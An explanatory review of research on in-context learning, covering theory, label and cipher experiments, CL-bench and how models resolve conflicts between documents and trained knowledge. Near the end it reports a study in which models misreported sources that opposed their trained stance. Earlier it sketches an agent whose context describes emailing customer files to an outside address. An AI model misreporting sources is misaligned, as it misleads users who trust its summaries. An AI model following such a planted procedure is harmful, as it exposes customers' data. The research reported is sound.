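Worked examples supply correct answers, but an agent often learns only whether an action succeeded. In *in-context reinforcement learning*, a model with fixed weights improves at a new task as its context fills with its own actions and their rewards. Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, describe how Laskin and colleagues, who coined the term, trained a model to imitate recorded histories of other algorithms learning by trial and error. The histories ran from poor early play to skilled late play, so the model had to reproduce the improvement. It still did better as its context grew when tested on a set of slot machines where the best choices were the opposite of those in training.

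Wang and colleagues find it unsurprising that a model can learn from its context when its training data showed algorithms learning. They are more surprised that the ability also appears after ordinary reinforcement learning, where the model only has to choose good actions or predict rewards accurately. They studied reward prediction, in which the model estimates how much reward will follow from each state of a small random environment, with later rewards counting for less.

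A standard method is *temporal difference learning*, which corrects an estimate by comparing it with the next one. Suppose a state has an estimated value of 8, the next step gives a reward of 1, and the state after that has an estimated value of 10. If future rewards count for 90 per cent, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so the method raises the estimate from 8 towards 10. Earlier work had found transformer weights that make each layer perform one round of these corrections. Wang and colleagues proved that, as the number of layers grows without limit, such a transformer's predictions approach the true values and its weights become an optimum of the training objective. In experiments with 30 layers, the prediction errors fell as the context grew longer.

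Transformers trained with a different algorithm, which uses the complete sequence of rewards instead of comparing neighbouring estimates, also ended up with weights that carry out temporal difference learning. The learning procedure inside a model can therefore differ from the one used to train it. However, the proofs and experiments both use simplified attention, and the model never has to choose an action.

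### How much can fixed weights represent?

Most of these results concern linear functions. Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Meet In-Context Learning*, proved something broader: for a wide class of functions, it is possible to build a single transformer that predicts any of them from noisy examples. It contains a fixed library of *n* simple features, chosen so that a weighted sum of them approximates every function in the class. Its layers then work out from the examples which weighting fits. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the average squared error is at most about

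√(1/N) + *n*/L + C/*n*

where N is the number of examples, L is the number of layers and C measures how varied the class of functions is. Four times as many examples halve the first term but do nothing to the other two. To shrink those, a designer needs a larger library and even more layers, both of which are fixed before anyone uses the model. The proof constructs the transformer by hand, so it doesn't show that training would ever find one like it.

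### What the accounts predict about new skills

If a model only recognises tasks, examples should help until the task is clear and then stop helping. A plain description of the task should work about as well as a long list of examples, and the model should not gain skills that training never supplied. If the model runs a learning algorithm, its accuracy should keep rising with more examples, harder functions should need more of them, and it could learn mappings that no training example contained. The distinction affects whether a gain from context is unshaped. Task recognition retrieves content that training feedback already shaped, whereas a learning algorithm can use a trained procedure to produce new content.

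Training still limits what a learned algorithm can do. Garg and colleagues' model handled some changes well, such as a new input that lay in a different region from the examples. But when they made all the inputs three times as large as in training, the error after 40 examples rose from 0.0006 to 0.58. Specialized training can also help. On small random decision trees, another of their transformers had an error of 0.12 after 100 examples, against 0.62 for XGBoost, a widely used method for fitting trees. Unlike XGBoost, the transformer had already trained on trees of exactly that kind.

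Models can sometimes learn tasks from context that they did not see in training. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes transformers that imitated a Bayesian predictor and also generalised to classes of function absent from pretraining. But Xie and colleagues' models failed on new concepts, so how far a model can go beyond its training seems to depend heavily on the kind of training it had.

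### From small models to deployed ones

The small-model experiments show that a system can learn a new function while its weights stay fixed. It is much less clear that deployed models learn in the same way. Garg and colleagues trained their transformers only on learning problems, whereas a commercial model trains mostly on text and then on a wide mixture of tasks. In 2022, they considered it an open question how far large language models learn like this. Li and colleagues cite 2023 experiments that found significant differences between in-context learning and gradient descent in practical settings.

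Their size probably helps deployed models learn from context. Larger transformers did better in both Garg's and Xie's experiments, and in Garg's, extra capacity often helped most when the prompts differed from those in training. But a larger model could use its capacity to store more tasks rather than to run a better learning algorithm, and accuracy alone can't distinguish the two. Tests on deployed models, which the next section covers, therefore have to use tasks that are unlikely to be in the training data.

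The billing agent raises the same difficulty. When it tries a repair, reads that a test failed and tries another, it may be doing in-context reinforcement learning or following debugging habits from training. One way to tell would be to give it a project where those habits fail, much as Laskin and colleagues reversed which slot machines were best, and see whether its choices improve over many attempts.

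## Does in-context learning acquire new skills or retrieve old ones?

Suppose a model reads ten film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", and then labels an eleventh correctly. It may have learned something from the labels, or it may have recognised a task it saw thousands of times in training. The answer would be the same in both cases, so experimenters change the task so that recall alone would fail. Later experiments have left less and less for the model to recall from training.

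### Random labels and meaningless labels

In 2022 Sewon Min and colleagues gave models examples with random labels, so that a review calling a film great might be labeled "negative". This made little difference to the models' accuracy, though it should have reduced it sharply if they were learning the task from the pairs of reviews and labels. The examples seemed mainly to help the model identify the kind of task, which it then performed using what it had learned in training.

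Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, point out that most of those experiments used models of up to 13 billion weights and only 16 examples. They tested larger models and more examples on 16 classification datasets covering sentiment, toxic language, topics and whether one sentence follows from another. In one condition the labels were random, so the pairs carried no information and any accuracy above guessing had to come from task recognition. In another, they removed all instructions and kept the correct grouping but replaced the label words with numbers, letters or symbols, for example labelling all positive reviews 1 and all negative ones 0. They drew a new assignment for every prompt, because trained models associate even "0" with "negative". A model can do well here only by inferring the assignment from the examples, which Pan and colleagues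 count as task learning.

With random labels, the smallest GPT-3 model, which has 350 million weights, still beat guessing by around 10 percentage points after eight examples. Larger models and longer prompts hardly improved on this. With meaningless labels, small models stayed at about the same accuracy however many examples they were given, while large ones improved steeply. Given 16 examples, the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 and a 66-billion-weight model called OPT did as well with meaningless labels as with ordinary correct ones. Min's finding therefore seems right for small models but misleading for large ones.

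This is a modest kind of learning, though. The model could already sort English reviews by sentiment, and two labels can be assigned in only two ways, so the context has to supply only one bit of information. On the harder task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy with meaningless labels rose more slowly. Pan and colleagues also concede that a large model might link the new labels to concepts from pretraining, which "could be considered an advanced form of 'task recognition'".

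### Examples in cipher

In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) changed the inputs instead of the labels. They replaced some of the tokens in every example with unrelated ones, so that "school" might become "apple" and "love" might become "today". The prompts read like nonsense and are very unlikely to resemble anything in the training data.

A model might do fairly well on scrambled text without learning the cipher, because the unchanged words still provide clues. Fang and colleagues therefore compared two ciphers that scramble the same set of tokens. The reversible cipher always gives a token the same replacement, while the irreversible one picks a random replacement each time the token appears, so there is no consistent mapping to learn. Unchanged words help equally in both cases, so the difference in accuracy estimates how much the model learned from the examples. To keep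 the comparison fair, they swapped only tokens of similar frequency and, where possible, chose examples that contained the test question's scrambled tokens.

The table shows the results for four open models of 7 to 9 billion weights, each given 20 examples. The averages are simple means over the four models.

| Test | Share of vocabulary scrambled | Accuracy from guessing | Average accuracy, irreversible cipher | Average gain from reversible cipher | Range of gains |
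|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of short reviews (SST-2) | 50% | 50% | 66.4% | 4.5 points | 3.7 to 5.0 |
| Sentiment of Amazon reviews | 60% | 50% | 73.8% | 5.0 points | 3.0 to 7.6 |
| Choosing a passage's ending (HellaSwag) | 30% | 25% | 36.4% | 2.9 points | −0.5 to 9.5 |
| Finding what a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande) | 10% | 50% | 58.0% | 0.7 points | −0.3 to 1.8 |

The gain is small but fairly consistent, with 13 of the 16 comparisons favouring the reversible cipher. More examples sometimes increased it, as task learning would predict. For Llama 3.1, going from five examples to 50 raised the gain from 4.7 to 10.1 points on Amazon reviews and from 2.6 to 6.5 points on short reviews. The gain did not grow on HellaSwag or WinoGrande, but they are poor tests for this. On HellaSwag, one of the four models scored about 26 per cent under both ciphers, barely above guessing, so it had almost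 no ability left to measure.

Model size made less difference here than in Pan's experiments. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 was more accurate than the 8-billion-weight version under both ciphers, but the difference in accuracy between the ciphers stayed about the same. Pan's smallest models had less than a twentieth as many weights as the smaller Llama, so perhaps much of the growth in task learning happens before models reach 8 billion weights.

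A model can also benefit from the reversible cipher without decoding it. If "today" appears in several glowing reviews, the model can learn that "today" goes with "positive" without working out that it stands for "love". Fang and colleagues looked for signs of decoding in the model's activations and found a weak trend. Decoding the cipher and learning the association both count as learning from the context, but the model already knew what a favourable review is.

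### A language from one book

Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet, so a model can hardly have learned it in training. For *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave models material from a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and a small collection of translated sentences, then asked for translations. They scored the output from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of characters it shared with a reference translation. The best model scored 44.7 from Kalamang into English and 45.8 from English into Kalamang. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

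This is much stronger evidence than a change of labels, because both the words and the grammar were new. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024), by Seth Aycock and colleagues, tested the book's grammatical explanations separately from its translated example sentences. Almost all the improvement came from the examples, although the original result had looked like learning from explanation, as a student would. The same held for Nepali and Guarani, which do appear in models' training data, though rarely. A conventional translation program fine-tuned on the translated sentences did about as well as a language model given the book.

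Grammatical information did help with two other tasks, judging whether a sentence is grammatical and labelling the parts of its words. For translation, the model seems mostly to have picked up words and phrases from the examples and relied on its trained skill at translating for the rest. Those words and phrases are still new knowledge, but the experiment gives little evidence that the model learned Kalamang grammar by reading about it.

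### New knowledge that experts wrote for the test

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at Tencent and Fudan University in China, built CL-bench to test whether models can learn substantial new knowledge from a context and use it. It has 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks, and an expert spent about 20 hours on each context and its tasks. The experts used three methods to keep the answers out of the models' training data. They invented material, such as a legal system for a fictional country or a programming language with its own syntax. They altered real material, for example by changing a scientific definition, so the context can contradict what the models learned in training. They also used recent or obscure documents, such as the manual for a newly released product.

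The context contains everything needed for an answer, so a model can't fail because of a bad search. About half of the tasks come in sequences where later tasks depend on earlier solutions. In one context, the model acts as an assistant for a drone delivery company and must turn requests into commands from the company's software manual. An operator asks it to deliver hazardous goods in gusting wind, and to skip the safety checks with a command that isn't in the manual. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the invented command. But its alternative left out the manual's command for requesting airspace, the drone's number and the destination, and it passed only two of the four grading checks.

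A *rubric* is a yes-or-no question that an expert wrote to check the answer. CL-bench has 31,607 rubrics, an average of 16.6 per task. GPT-5.1 grades the answers, and a task counts as solved only if its answer passes every rubric.

To see how much the models could do from training alone, Dou and colleagues removed the contexts. GPT-5.1 then solved 0.9 per cent of 1,000 sampled tasks, according to *ContextGuard* (2026). With the contexts, it solved 23.7 per cent, the best result among ten leading models, which averaged 17.2 per cent.

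The strict scoring affects how to read all three numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has the same chance of passing each rubric and that the rubrics are independent. With 16.6 rubrics per task,

chance of solving a task = (chance of passing one rubric)^16.6

| Chance of passing one rubric | Chance of solving the task |
|---|---|
| 75% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 17% |
| 92% | 25% |
| 95% | 43% |

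One misunderstanding can fail several rubrics at once, so real rubrics are not independent and the figures in the table are not estimates of how the models did. But they show that a model could get most details right and still score near 20 per cent, or guess many of them correctly without the context and still score below 1 per cent. The test without contexts rules out solving whole tasks from memory, but the models may still have had relevant knowledge from training.

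Strict scoring also magnifies the judge's mistakes, because a single wrong "no" fails an entire answer. Annotators checked 100 gradings by the judge, GPT-5.1, and found more than 90 per cent accurate, and two other models agreed with it over 90 per cent of the time. But a judge that wrongly rejected only 1 per cent of the rubrics an answer had met would still fail about 15 per cent of perfect answers. CL-bench also has no human scores for comparison. Dou and colleagues note that the experts who wrote the material would be biased subjects, and that people without any background might not be able to follow it.

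### Where the models failed

Dou and colleagues sort the contexts into four categories. In the first three, the context states the knowledge and the model has to apply it. In the fourth, *empirical discovery and simulation*, the model has to work out a pattern from data or reason about a simulated environment.

| Category | Tasks | Average input, in tokens | GPT-5.1 | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
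| Domain knowledge, such as fictional law or finance | 663 | 8,300 | 25.3% | 17.9% |
| Rule systems, such as new games or programming languages | 566 | 12,200 | 23.7% | 17.3% |
| Procedures, such as manuals and workflows | 471 | 8,500 | 23.8% | 18.5% |
| Empirical discovery and simulation | 199 | 16,700 | 18.1% | 11.8% |

They conclude that models are worse at inducing laws than at applying stated ones. The gap of about six points is clear, but the difficulty of induction may not fully explain it. The fourth category has the longest contexts, and every model did worse as the input grew. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fell by more than 20 points between the shortest and longest inputs. The category also mixes different kinds of work. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1 per cent of tasks on experimental data, such as measurements of electrons spiralling in a magnetic field, which is more than its average in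 any of the other three categories. It solved 16.8 per cent of tasks on observational data, and most models solved less than 11 per cent of the simulation tasks. Models therefore seem quite capable of some kinds of induction, perhaps because fitting a law to clean measurements is a familiar textbook exercise.

Scores varied even more across the rule systems. Every model solved more than 29 per cent of the tasks on legal and regulatory texts, which read like reference manuals, and where the task is mainly to find the right provision. On invented mathematical systems, most solved less than 15 per cent. Models also did much worse at legal advice, which requires weighing evidence and reaching a judgement, than at looking up regulations. For one model the gap was more than 25 points. Models did best on the tasks closest to lookup, and finding and applying a passage is surely among the skills that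 training covers most thoroughly.

The errors support the same conclusion. Depending on the model, 55 to 66 per cent of failed answers ignored something in the context, 60 to 66 per cent misused it, and 33 to 46 per cent broke a formatting instruction. Some answers had more than one of these faults. Better models ignored the context less often, but all ten models misused it at about the same rate. More computing at answer time helped only a little. Raising GPT-5.1's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent.

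Very few failures on CL-bench come from missing information. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) classified 17,502 of the requirements behind its tasks and traced 95.5 per cent of them to the task or its context. The context stated 71.6 per cent outright, and only 0.4 per cent could not be derived from it. The paper also tested twelve methods for helping a model use a context, and they gained little over giving it the full text. Much of the difficulty seems to be keeping track of many scattered requirements at once rather than understanding new ideas.

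### Newer results

The ten models are now old, and even among them, newer models did not always do better. GPT-5.2 solved 18.1 per cent, far less than GPT-5.1, because it more often lost track of long arguments and broke rules stated in the context. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, follows the benchmark's public leaderboard and reports rates overall and for each category.

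In October 2026, *Ask Before You Answer* (2026) gave 28.1 per cent as the best reported result on CL-bench. GPT-5.1 achieved it with a scaffold that derives requirements from the context, writes an answer, then checks the answer for faults and repairs them. The scaffold also shows the model sample rubrics, so part of the gain may come from learning what the graders check. Because the underlying model was the same, the 4.4-point rise is evidence about scaffolds and a poor guide to what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

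A companion test, *CL-bench Life* (2026), replaced the experts' material with everyday records. One task is to find the largest recurring waste of money in four months of bank statements. Models again scored close to zero without the context. Giving them more attempts raised the chance that at least one would succeed, but the gains slowed sharply after eight attempts, and the chance that every attempt would succeed fell steeply. The benchmark's developers take this to mean that the difficulty lies in learning from the context, not in trying too few approaches.

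Its judge, again GPT-5.1, agreed with two other models on about 93 per cent of rubrics. The test has 405 tasks and 5,348 rubrics, about 13 per task, so the judges differed on roughly one rubric per task on average. The disagreements may cluster in a few difficult tasks, but a small difference in score between two tested models could easily depend on the choice of judge.

### How the mix of training tasks sets limits

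If training gives a model its procedure for learning from context, the range of training tasks should affect what the model can later learn that way. The previous section's formula for weighing tasks suggests this, since a task with a tiny prior probability needs a lot of evidence before the model acts on it.

Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, study the effect mathematically. They describe each task by a set of numbers, θ, and treat pretraining as drawing many tasks at random from a distribution. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, unusual tasks are rare but still more likely than in a light-tailed one, such as the bell curve, where their probability falls to almost nothing. One of their examples is a quantity that varies randomly but drifts back towards an average, as a temperature might. Here, θ consists of the average and the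 speed of return, and the model has to infer both from past values to predict the next one.

The shape of the tail makes an enormous difference to unusual tasks. Suppose θ is a single number, usually near 0, and the true task has θ = 10. Under a standard bell curve, the prior density at 10 is e^(−50) times the density at 0, or about 1 in 5 × 10²¹. Under one common heavy-tailed curve, Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, the ratio is

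(1 + 10²/3)^(−2) ≈ 1 in 1,200

If each example is five times as likely under the true task as under the typical one, as in the previous section's cities example, the true task becomes the more probable of the two after 5 examples under the heavy-tailed prior and after 32 under the bell curve.

Heavy tails have a cost as well. A model trained on a limited number of tasks sees only a few of the unusual ones, and those few may give a poor picture of the rest. Azizian and Hasan bound the difference between a model's average error on new tasks and its error in training. Leaving out constants and a factor for the level of confidence, the bound is

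L × √(T/N) × (1 + A√T + BT)

N is the number of training tasks and T is the length of each sequence. L measures how strongly the model's predictions react when one item in the sequence changes, A how strongly the task affects the data, and B how strongly each item depends on earlier ones. If everything else stays fixed, halving the bound requires four times as many training tasks. This form of the guarantee also requires a tail light enough for the number of tasks. Heavy tails therefore help a model select the right task when the test differs from training, but they make it generalise worse when training data are scarce. Experiments on random processes, including some with long memory, agreed with the predictions.

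Azizian and Hasan review earlier work that found a similar pattern. Heavier tails improved in-context learning up to a point and then harmed it, and models generalized only to a limited extent to tasks outside the training distribution. These results concern numerical tasks, and nobody has measured the distribution of "tasks" in a commercial model's pretraining text. Still, they make it plausible that a deployed model adapts easily to a new contract or product manual, because its training contained many similar documents, but struggles with a new kind of mathematics. The scores on CL-bench's rule systems fit that explanation but do not prove it.

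### Is a new combination a new skill?

Suppose a model reads the rules of a newly invented card game in its context and then plays correctly. Before reading them, it could already compare numbers, keep track of whose turn it is and follow instructions of the form "if this, then that". Whether it has acquired a new skill or only used old ones is partly a dispute about words, but the two sides would also expect different things from future systems.

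One reason to call the skill new is that the model could not play the game before it read the rules. Training also can't have stored every such game, because even 50 elementary steps can be combined into 50¹⁰, or nearly 10¹⁷, different ten-step procedures, far more than the number of examples in any training run. The model must have put the procedure together when it read the rules. People also learn by combining steps they already know. Long division consists of multiplying, subtracting and copying down digits, but we still say that a child who masters it has learned something.

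The case against is that the model is like a spreadsheet program, which can calculate a formula nobody has typed before but only by doing what its makers built it to do. On this view, training gave the model a general ability to follow rules, and the context supplied the rules. Dou and colleagues come close to this position when they write that in their tests "the *knowledge* is new, while the *reasoning capabilities*" come from the model. The comparison with the child also fails, because a child who has practised long division no longer needs the textbook. A model with fixed weights still needs the rules in its context, and it loses them after the session unless the system saves and reloads them.

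The spreadsheet comparison works well for the card game and less well for some of the other evidence. A spreadsheet has to be given its formula, but nobody gave the model the code in the cipher experiments, and in the experimental-data tasks GPT-5.1 sometimes worked out a law that the context did not state. With Kalamang, the models gained far more from examples than from written rules, the opposite of what one would expect from a system that only follows instructions. A defender of the comparison can correctly reply that inferring a pattern from examples is itself a trained ability, but this makes the claim hard to test, because any success could then count as retrieval of some sufficiently general skill. Human learning would also count as retrieval by that standard, since people learn with abilities they already have.

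The evidence supports a position between acquisition and retrieval. Models do acquire mappings, vocabulary and procedures from context that their weights did not contain, but only within a range set by training. They are much less reliable when they must track many new requirements or reason within an unfamiliar formal system. It is therefore more useful to ask what the model would have done without the context, and how far its trained abilities extend, than to ask whether a skill is new or retrieved.

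A new combination of familiar skills can raise the worry about training feedback as much as a wholly new ability can. Training may have rewarded the billing agent for reading customer files and, separately, for sending email. A document in its context could then describe a procedure for reading customer files and emailing them to an outside address. The agent would be well practised at each step, but training feedback might never have rewarded or corrected the whole procedure.

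## What happens when context contradicts trained knowledge?

Much of the material in the tests so far was new to the models. A deployed system also receives documents that contradict its training, because the facts have changed, a company does things its own way, or the document is wrong. The model then has two answers, one from its weights and one from its context. Researchers call this a *knowledge conflict* and study it by creating conflicts on purpose and counting how often the model gives each answer.

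### One false sentence

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 450 factual questions, such as who directed the film *Supercock* (Gus Trikonis). In the first version, the prompt began with a sentence giving a false answer, in this case David Nutter. In the second, the model first answered the question unaided, and the next message presented the false sentence as a new source that disagreed. In the third, which used 100 of the questions, the prompt told the model to rely on its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

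| Model | False sentence alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

The instruction in the prompt mattered most. When told to use only the document, all five models gave the false answer almost every time.

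The first column overstates how much knowledge the models gave up. Without any document they answered only 40 to 62 per cent of the questions correctly, so the false sentence often replaced one wrong answer with another. A sentence placed just before a question also reads like a premise, and a person might well answer "David Nutter" just to go along with it. The second version adds the words "New source disagrees" as well as the model's earlier answer, and those words may account for part of the drop. The questions are mostly about films, books and similar works, so the rates may not hold for medicine or law.

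### Reversed labels

An older design uses worked examples instead of a document. In a *flipped-label test*, every favourable review in the prompt is labelled "negative" and every unfavourable one "positive". This is harder than learning the meaningless labels in Pan's experiments, because the model has to reverse a meaning it already has. Researchers score the answers against the true labels, so low accuracy is a sign that the model has learned from the examples. With two labels, a model that ignores the examples keeps its usual accuracy, one that guesses scores about 50 per cent, and one that reverses the labels completely falls towards zero.

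In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) ran the test on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights, giving them up to eight examples. With reversed labels, the accuracy of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model on short film reviews fell from 90.4 to 47.4 per cent, about what guessing would give. The paper concludes that such models cannot reverse labels, because their "semantic override rate" was exactly zero. But that rate counts only answers that match both the true label and the reversed one, so it is always zero. The accuracy figures support the weaker conclusion that eight examples disturbed the trained meaning of the labels without replacing it.

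In earlier experiments, larger models went further in following reversed labels. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, used 16 examples per label. When the labels were reversed, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 to 22.5 per cent, and following the reversal perfectly would have brought it to 9.7. Small models hardly changed, and even the largest original GPT-3 model fell only to the level of guessing. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31 per cent, but the versions with *instruction tuning*, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, never fell clearly below guessing. Instruction tuning also made the models better at learning meaningless labels, so it seems to have strengthened both their learning of new labels and their reliance on the usual meanings of familiar ones. It doesn't always prevent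 reversal, though, since OpenAI had also trained text-davinci-002 to follow instructions.

Size, too, is only part of the explanation. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), even models with little more than a billion weights improved at flipped-label tasks as they read examples. That study measured improvement, so a model could do well without completely reversing the labels. The number of examples also matters. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a model needed substantially more examples to flip sentiment labels than to take on a different persona. Krishna Kumar's eight examples may have been too few, although the paper cites earlier work in which small models struggled even with hundreds.

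### Altered documents

For *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) collected 1,294 questions on drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a document that answered it, and then changed the answer in the document by small or large amounts. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation. The original document correctly gave 30 mg, but without the document, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. GPT-4o answered 30 mg when given the original document and 45 mg when the document was changed to say 45 mg, but it went back to 20 mg when the document was changed to say 300 mg.

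This design measures how often a model adopts a false document when its own answer was right, and how often it keeps a wrong answer when the document is right. A test with only false documents would miss the second error, so a model that ignored every document would get a perfect score. GPT-4o made the first error in 60.8 per cent of the relevant cases, and Claude Opus, then Anthropic's largest model, in 31.3 per cent. Both made the second error in only about 4 per cent.

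### How far a context moves an answer

Counting final answers misses smaller shifts. A context may cut a model's confidence in its old answer from 99 to 60 per cent without changing the answer. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, therefore measure the whole distribution of probabilities over possible answers. The *persuasion score* of a context *c* for a question *q* is

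ψ(c, q) = Σ_a p(a | c, q) ln [p(a | c, q) / p(a | q)]

Here p(a | c, q) is the probability of answer *a* after the model reads the context, and p(a | q) is its average probability over all the contexts. The score is zero if the context leaves the answers at their average and rises as they move away from it. The *susceptibility score* of a question is the average persuasion score of the contexts, weighted by how likely each one is:

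χ(q) = Σ_c p(c) ψ(c, q)

Suppose ten equally likely contexts precede a question about the capital of Slovenia, and on average the model gives Ljubljana 90 per cent and "Oz" 10 per cent. One context states that the capital is Oz, and after it the probabilities are 20 and 80 per cent. Its persuasion score is

0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9) ≈ 1.36

To give the same average, the other nine contexts must each leave Ljubljana at about 97.8 per cent, for a score of about 0.05 each. The question's susceptibility is then (1.36 + 9 × 0.05)/10, or about 0.18. This is low, even though one context changed the model's probabilities a lot.

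A model can have a high persuasion score without having moved towards the answer stated in the context, because it may have become more confident in its original answer or switched to a third one. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a *targeted persuasion score*, which measures how far a context shifts the model's original answers towards a chosen target.

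Du and colleagues applied their scores to Pythia, a family of open models with public training text and up to 12 billion weights. Contexts were almost always more persuasive when they mentioned the subject of the question. Adding a word such as "definitely" made contexts more persuasive for yes-or-no questions but rarely for open ones.

### What makes a context lose

In ClashEval, a model followed the document less often when it was more confident in its own answer. For every additional 10 percentage points of probability it gave that answer, it followed the document 1 to 4.5 percentage points less often, depending on the subject.

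Models also resist contradiction more on familiar subjects. After committing to an answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched to the false one for 95.3 per cent of obscure subjects but 71.7 per cent of well-known ones. Jeripity Venkata measures fame by Wikipedia page views and fits a curve in which Claude's odds of switching are multiplied by about 0.68 each time the natural logarithm of the views rises by one. On that curve, if Claude switched 95 per cent of the time on one subject, it would switch about 76 per cent of the time on a subject with 100 times as many views. Du and colleagues found that a Pythia model was also significantly harder to sway about real names than invented ones for 73 of 122 open question topics.

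How often a fact changes may matter more than how famous it is. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that context was least effective at changing models' answers about facts that change over time or are in dispute. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when measuring change by the number of edits to a subject's database entry, but that test mostly covered stable facts such as who directed a film. If the first result is right, supplying documents to keep a model up to date works least well for changing facts, where the model needs them most.

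Models are more likely to reject a claim that contradicts their trained knowledge if it is implausible, as with the 300 mg dose. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) first tested each model's knowledge and then wrote passages that contradicted it. If a model attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a boulder, a plausible passage might attribute them to Mars's gravity and an implausible one to a dance party. The researchers told the models to ignore the passage and use their own knowledge. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2 per cent when the passage agreed with its knowledge, 71.8 per cent when the contradiction was implausible and 33.7 per cent when it was plausible.

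That result seems to conflict with the last column of the table above, where GPT-5.5 almost always kept its own answer under a similar instruction. But the two tests differ in several ways, including that Sun's passages were longer than one sentence and Jeripity Venkata's prompt also warned of errors. Many of Sun's plausible passages came from questions with more than one acceptable answer, so a model that followed them disobeyed the instruction but did not necessarily say anything false.

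When the context holds several documents, their order and total length affect how much a model relies on each one. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* that seven models favoured the earlier evidence when passages in the context disagreed. A longer context weakens the influence of both true and false documents. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to the prompt, GPT-4o adopted a false document's answer in 38.3 per cent of cases, down from 58.2, and Claude Opus adopted a correct document's answer in 77.8 per cent, down from 90.1. Repeating a passage strengthens its influence, and Sun and colleagues found repetition about as effective as adding an explanation.

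Training can also leave a model with a stance that outweighs a source. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models could work faithfully from sources that opposed their trained stance. In 65.1 per cent of its reasoning on these sources, Claude Sonnet argued that the source was misinformation and then misreported it. On safety and social topics, the share was 96.7 per cent. GPT-4o more often misreported the source without mentioning the disagreement. This would be harder to notice for someone who asked only for a summary.

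### The cost of trusting documents, and of distrusting them

A model that always defers to the documents it is given will repeat their errors. In 2024, Google's AI search summaries advised people to put glue on pizza, presumably after retrieving a satirical or mistaken page. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) gave three small open models a misleading passage and the option of declining to answer. Of the 2,350 answers they gave anyway, 59.6 per cent repeated the planted claim and 4.3 per cent were correct. The rest were other wrong answers, so a false document can do harm even when the model doesn't copy it.

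A model that never yields to its context has the opposite problem, because it can't learn anything that contradicts its training. This causes trouble when models judge answers. Sun and colleagues describe a passage that recommends motor oil for toothache and an answer that repeats this faithfully. GPT-4o only had to check whether the answer matched the passage's main point, that a toothache can be treated at home, but it marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous. CL-bench also uses a model as its judge and includes deliberately altered facts, so some faithful answers may have lost marks in the same way.

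Wu and colleagues tried to reduce the first error by comparing how confident a model was with and without the document. If its confidence ranked higher without the document, they kept the answer it gave without it. The GPT-4o error rates below are double the published ones, because Wu and colleagues report each error as a share of all conflicts and weight the two kinds of conflict equally.

| GPT-4o | Without the correction | With the correction |
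|---|---|---|
| Adopts a false document although its own answer was right | 61% | 21% |
| Keeps its wrong answer although the document was right | 4% | 17% |

Whether this is an improvement depends on how often the documents are wrong. Let *f* be the share of conflicts in which the document is false and the model's answer true. The error rates are then

without the correction: 0.61*f* + 0.04(1 − *f*)

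with the correction: 0.21*f* + 0.17(1 − *f*)

The error rates with and without the correction are equal when *f*, the share of conflicting documents that are false, is about a quarter. If half of the conflicting documents are false, the correction cuts errors from about 33 to 19 per cent. If only one in twenty is false, it raises them from about 7 to 17 per cent. A company that maintains its own manuals should probably let the model defer to them, while some resistance is more useful in a system that reads the open web. No single setting suits both kinds of text, and a deployed agent often reads both in one session.

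### How much new knowledge can get in?

Software libraries provide natural conflicts between context and trained knowledge, because their functions change after a model's training ends. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, collected 270 such changes and asked 11 models, all trained on data from before 2024, to write code using them. When the models were given only a short note about the change, 74.6 per cent of their programs used the update, and 42.6 per cent of those ran. With the full documentation, the figures rose to 92.9 and 66.4 per cent. Multiplying each pair gives the share of all programs that both used the update and ran, which was roughly 32 per cent with the note alone and 62 per cent with the documentation. Asking the models to reason first and then check their code raised the share of programs using the update that ran from 66.4 to about 74 per cent.

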